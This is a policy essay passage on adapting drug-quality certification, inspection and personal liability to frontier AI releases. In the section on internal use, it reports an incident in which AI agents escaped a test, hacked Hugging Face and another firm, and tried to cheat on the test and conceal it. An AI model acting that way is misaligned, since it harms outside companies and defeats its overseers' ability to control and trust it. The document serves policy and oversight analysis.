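A regulator could instead settle a separate specification for each model. *Certified Safe* adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft designs. A developer would need authorisation before training a large model, and during training would agree with the regulator which requirements the model must meet and how to show that it meets them. Medicines are similar in that each has its own specification. In the invented case, the two sides would have fixed the test method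 and the threshold months before there was a launch date to protect. They could still miss a hazard nobody had thought to list, as happened with NDMA in valsartan.

A factory may make the same tablet thousands of times, so its QP knows what a normal batch looks like. A new frontier model has no earlier batches, so releasing it is more like approving a new medicine than releasing another batch of an old one. The developer's procedures do repeat, however, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should often focus on those procedures and activities rather than narrowly on the properties of models. GMP already regulates drug factories in a similar way. An AI certifier could vouch that the company kept every test result and investigated every unusual one, even if nobody can state how much danger is acceptable.

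Inspection may be easier for AI than for medicines. The July *FRONTIER Act* would have given licensed outside verifiers access to the largest developers' unredacted records, staff and systems, and fined developers that refused up to $1 million a day. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring government tests before release will work only if the federal testing centre, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep pace with every new model. But it also says that with so few labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by private firms that do not exist yet. The FDA has a much larger task and leaves many drug factories uninspected for years.

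AI has no licensed profession like the QPs. A legislature could create a licence fairly quickly, but examiners would also need an established body of knowledge to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Examiners could test candidates with some confidence on statistics and record-keeping, but with less confidence on which safeguards work. It would take even longer for certifiers to expect one another to refuse certification when a release does not meet the standard.

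### Models in internal use, and models that change

Unlike a bad drug batch held in a warehouse, an AI model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with at least one other company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and hide what they had done. Outside investigators found that around 700 agents took part. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions that it had not noticed. Slabe also cites a legal analysis concluding that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack.

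A certificate required only at release would have come too late. In the invented case, too, staff may have been using the model for weeks by the time of the Thursday test. The certifier would therefore need to approve the model in stages, once before its first run in a sealed environment and again before wide use inside the company. She could not demand full test results at the first stage, because someone has to run the model to test it. The US quality unit is a precedent for approval in stages, since it can reject ingredients and half-finished material as well as finished medicines.

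Several proposals already cover internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). The July *FRONTIER Act* relied partly on developers' own summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Three months is slow for an incident like July's, although a separate rule required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

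Models also change after release, while a tablet stays much the same until it expires. Suppose the company releases its model with a strict filter on biology questions, then loosens the filter three weeks later because students complain. The product is now more dangerous, even though the underlying model is the same. A certificate should therefore cover both the model and its safeguards, and lapse when the company significantly changes either.

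Someone has to decide which changes are significant. The July *FRONTIER Act* counts a change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, as significant if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition is circular, so the bill leaves the criteria to a new federal official. Drug companies have the same difficulty with change control, the procedure in which Huahai failed to consider what its new solvent might produce.

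After release, a developer can switch off a model on its own servers far faster than pharmacies can clear a recalled drug from their shelves. But if it has published the weights, the files needed to run the model, it cannot get them back.

### When two tests disagree

An AI developer could adopt the drug laboratories' rules on retesting immediately, but a discrepancy between two of its test results can mean something different. If a tablet sample gives 93.8 percent and then 99 percent, one of the results may be wrong. If a model solves 40 percent of the problems and then 48 percent with better instructions, both results may be right, because the first tester did not draw out everything the model can do. Averaging the two gives 44 percent, which understates what a determined user could achieve.

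Always counting the highest score would penalise companies for testing more. Suppose a model's true ability is 46 percent and the company tests it five times, each time on 250 new problems. Each test has about an 11 percent chance of reaching the threshold by luck, so there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one will. The rules should therefore treat better instructions as a new method whose result replaces the old one, and treat repeated runs of one method as a single larger test. In the invented case, the Thursday method would become the standard, and the company would run it again on more problems before deciding.

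An outside laboratory could run that test, much as importers retest medicines in the EU, but it would need to know exactly what the company's tester did. Published evaluation reports often omit these details, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that this makes them hard to interpret.

### Proposals for signatures and personal liability

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require developers to name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for their safety framework, confirm before deploying a frontier model that they had implemented the framework, and publicly certify their compliance. The developer gives these assurances as a company, so the officer doesn't have to sign anything. The proposal sets no qualifications for the officer and mentions no personal penalty. It would prohibit intentionally false statements and let the attorney general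 seek civil penalties, but companies would have 30 days to correct a violation, so a developer could release a model with its checks unfinished and complete the file afterward.

The July *FRONTIER Act* would require the lead partner of a licensed outside verification firm to sign a personal certification at least every six months. The partner would certify that the firm's report on a developer was accurate and complete, and that the firm was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. The government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, as under Ranbaxy's consent decree. The partner would vouch for the report and not approve individual models, so the role is closer to an audit partner's than to a QP's. OpenAI supports the bill's third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

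Verification firms would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims could prove wilful misconduct. A firm could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That exception would give the firm a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

The bill's deadlines would not fit the invented case well. If the verifier decided on Thursday that the new score invalidated its last report, it would have seven days to tell the government, and the model would be on sale by then. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, by Sunday, but a score just under the threshold probably wouldn't count as imminent. If the government issued an emergency order, the order would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer to defy it, and the Office of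 Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that wilful violations would be crimes. An executive who released the model despite the order could therefore face charges.

Others would make executives liable without waiting for an order. Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, co-founded a hair supplement company and was legally responsible for a product that people swallowed. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, he argues that such liability makes leaders look for risks beyond the checklist. He wants consequences for AI executives who knowingly release products with serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems, and leaves open whether the law should be civil or criminal. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also supports personal liability, because lawsuits take years and would probably end in fines too small to matter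 to AI companies.

Tsetis proposes weaker liability than the Park doctrine because his version depends on what the chief executive knows. This weakens his argument, since it gives the executive a reason not to hear about the Thursday test. Liability for underfunding the safety team would partly solve this problem.

Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as precedents but would charge the company instead of its officers. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company's AI system, whether released or used internally, caused harm above a set level. The company could then avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. He bases this on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. If the invented model later helped someone cause such harm, the trial would be about whether a reasonable company would have released it at 48 percent.

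Other proposals concentrate on developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead protect developers from negligence suits and similar claims over misuse by their users if they submitted to private oversight. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, which would presumably include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

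### Arguments against a personal certifier

Executives could blame the certifier for a decision they had pressured her to make, as they can in the pharmaceutical industry. The risk is probably greater for AI because the science is less settled, so after a disaster someone will always be able to name a test she could have asked for.

Capable people may also refuse the job, because anyone who can judge a frontier model can earn a great deal by building one, without putting a licence at risk. Giving certifiers the kind of immunity that the July *FRONTIER Act* offered to verification firms would make recruitment easier, but it would leave them with no personal risk, much like the head of a US quality unit.

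Those who do take the job may become too cautious, since a certifier can lose her licence over a harmful release but not over a useful model that never comes out. *What Should Be Done*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted similar caution from officials, who would answer "no" when developers asked to release models at least as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, until a standard gave them a sense that the models were safe. Slabe similarly objects that strict criminal liability would convict a careful lab along with a negligent one and deter useful work. An agreed specification would help with both problems, because a certifier who can point to the required tests has less to fear from signing.

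Concealment worries me less in a factory than in a laboratory that chooses its own tests.

An AI developer largely decides what to test, and nobody had to run the Thursday test. If its result can lead to the certifier losing her licence or the chief executive going to prison, the developer may give the tester other work next time. A drug company has less room to avoid bad results, because its specification lists tests that it must run on every batch. An AI law that punished individuals would need a similar list, and outside testers who could add to it. Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, argues that extending the Park doctrine would probably increase corporate crime and hold back efforts to build healthier company cultures, while Sepinwall (2014), in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, defends the doctrine.

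### What a company could do without a new law

| Measure | Can a company adopt it alone? | What a law would add |
|---|---|---|
| The head of safety can block a release | Yes | The board could not take the power away |
| The company fixes its tests and retest rules in advance | Yes | Competitors would have to do the same |
| A named person signs for each model and major update | Yes | Qualifications, a licence and a penalty |
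| The regulator hears about disputes and close results | Partly, by writing to an agency voluntarily | An official with a duty to respond |
| Outsiders can inspect the records | Yes, by contract | Access that the company cannot withdraw |
| Executives are liable without proof of intent | No | The offence itself |

A company's own rules are least reliable in a week like the hypothetical one, because the board can rewrite them after a competitor's launch. In late September 2026, leaders of several large AI companies signed a White House accord on internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety, but Tsetis points out that it is voluntary.

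A company can make it harder for itself to back out. Its contract with an outside evaluator could require the evaluator to report any dispute to a government agency, as Ranbaxy's experts had to. The company could also make commitments to a state attorney general, as OpenAI did when it restructured.

States could add some of the missing pieces before Congress acts. Illinois now has a frontier AI law, as do California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Requiring a named officer to sign the risk assessment would be a small change to such a law. Licensing a profession or creating a Park-style offence would take much more work, and lawmakers would first have to define what counts as a violation.
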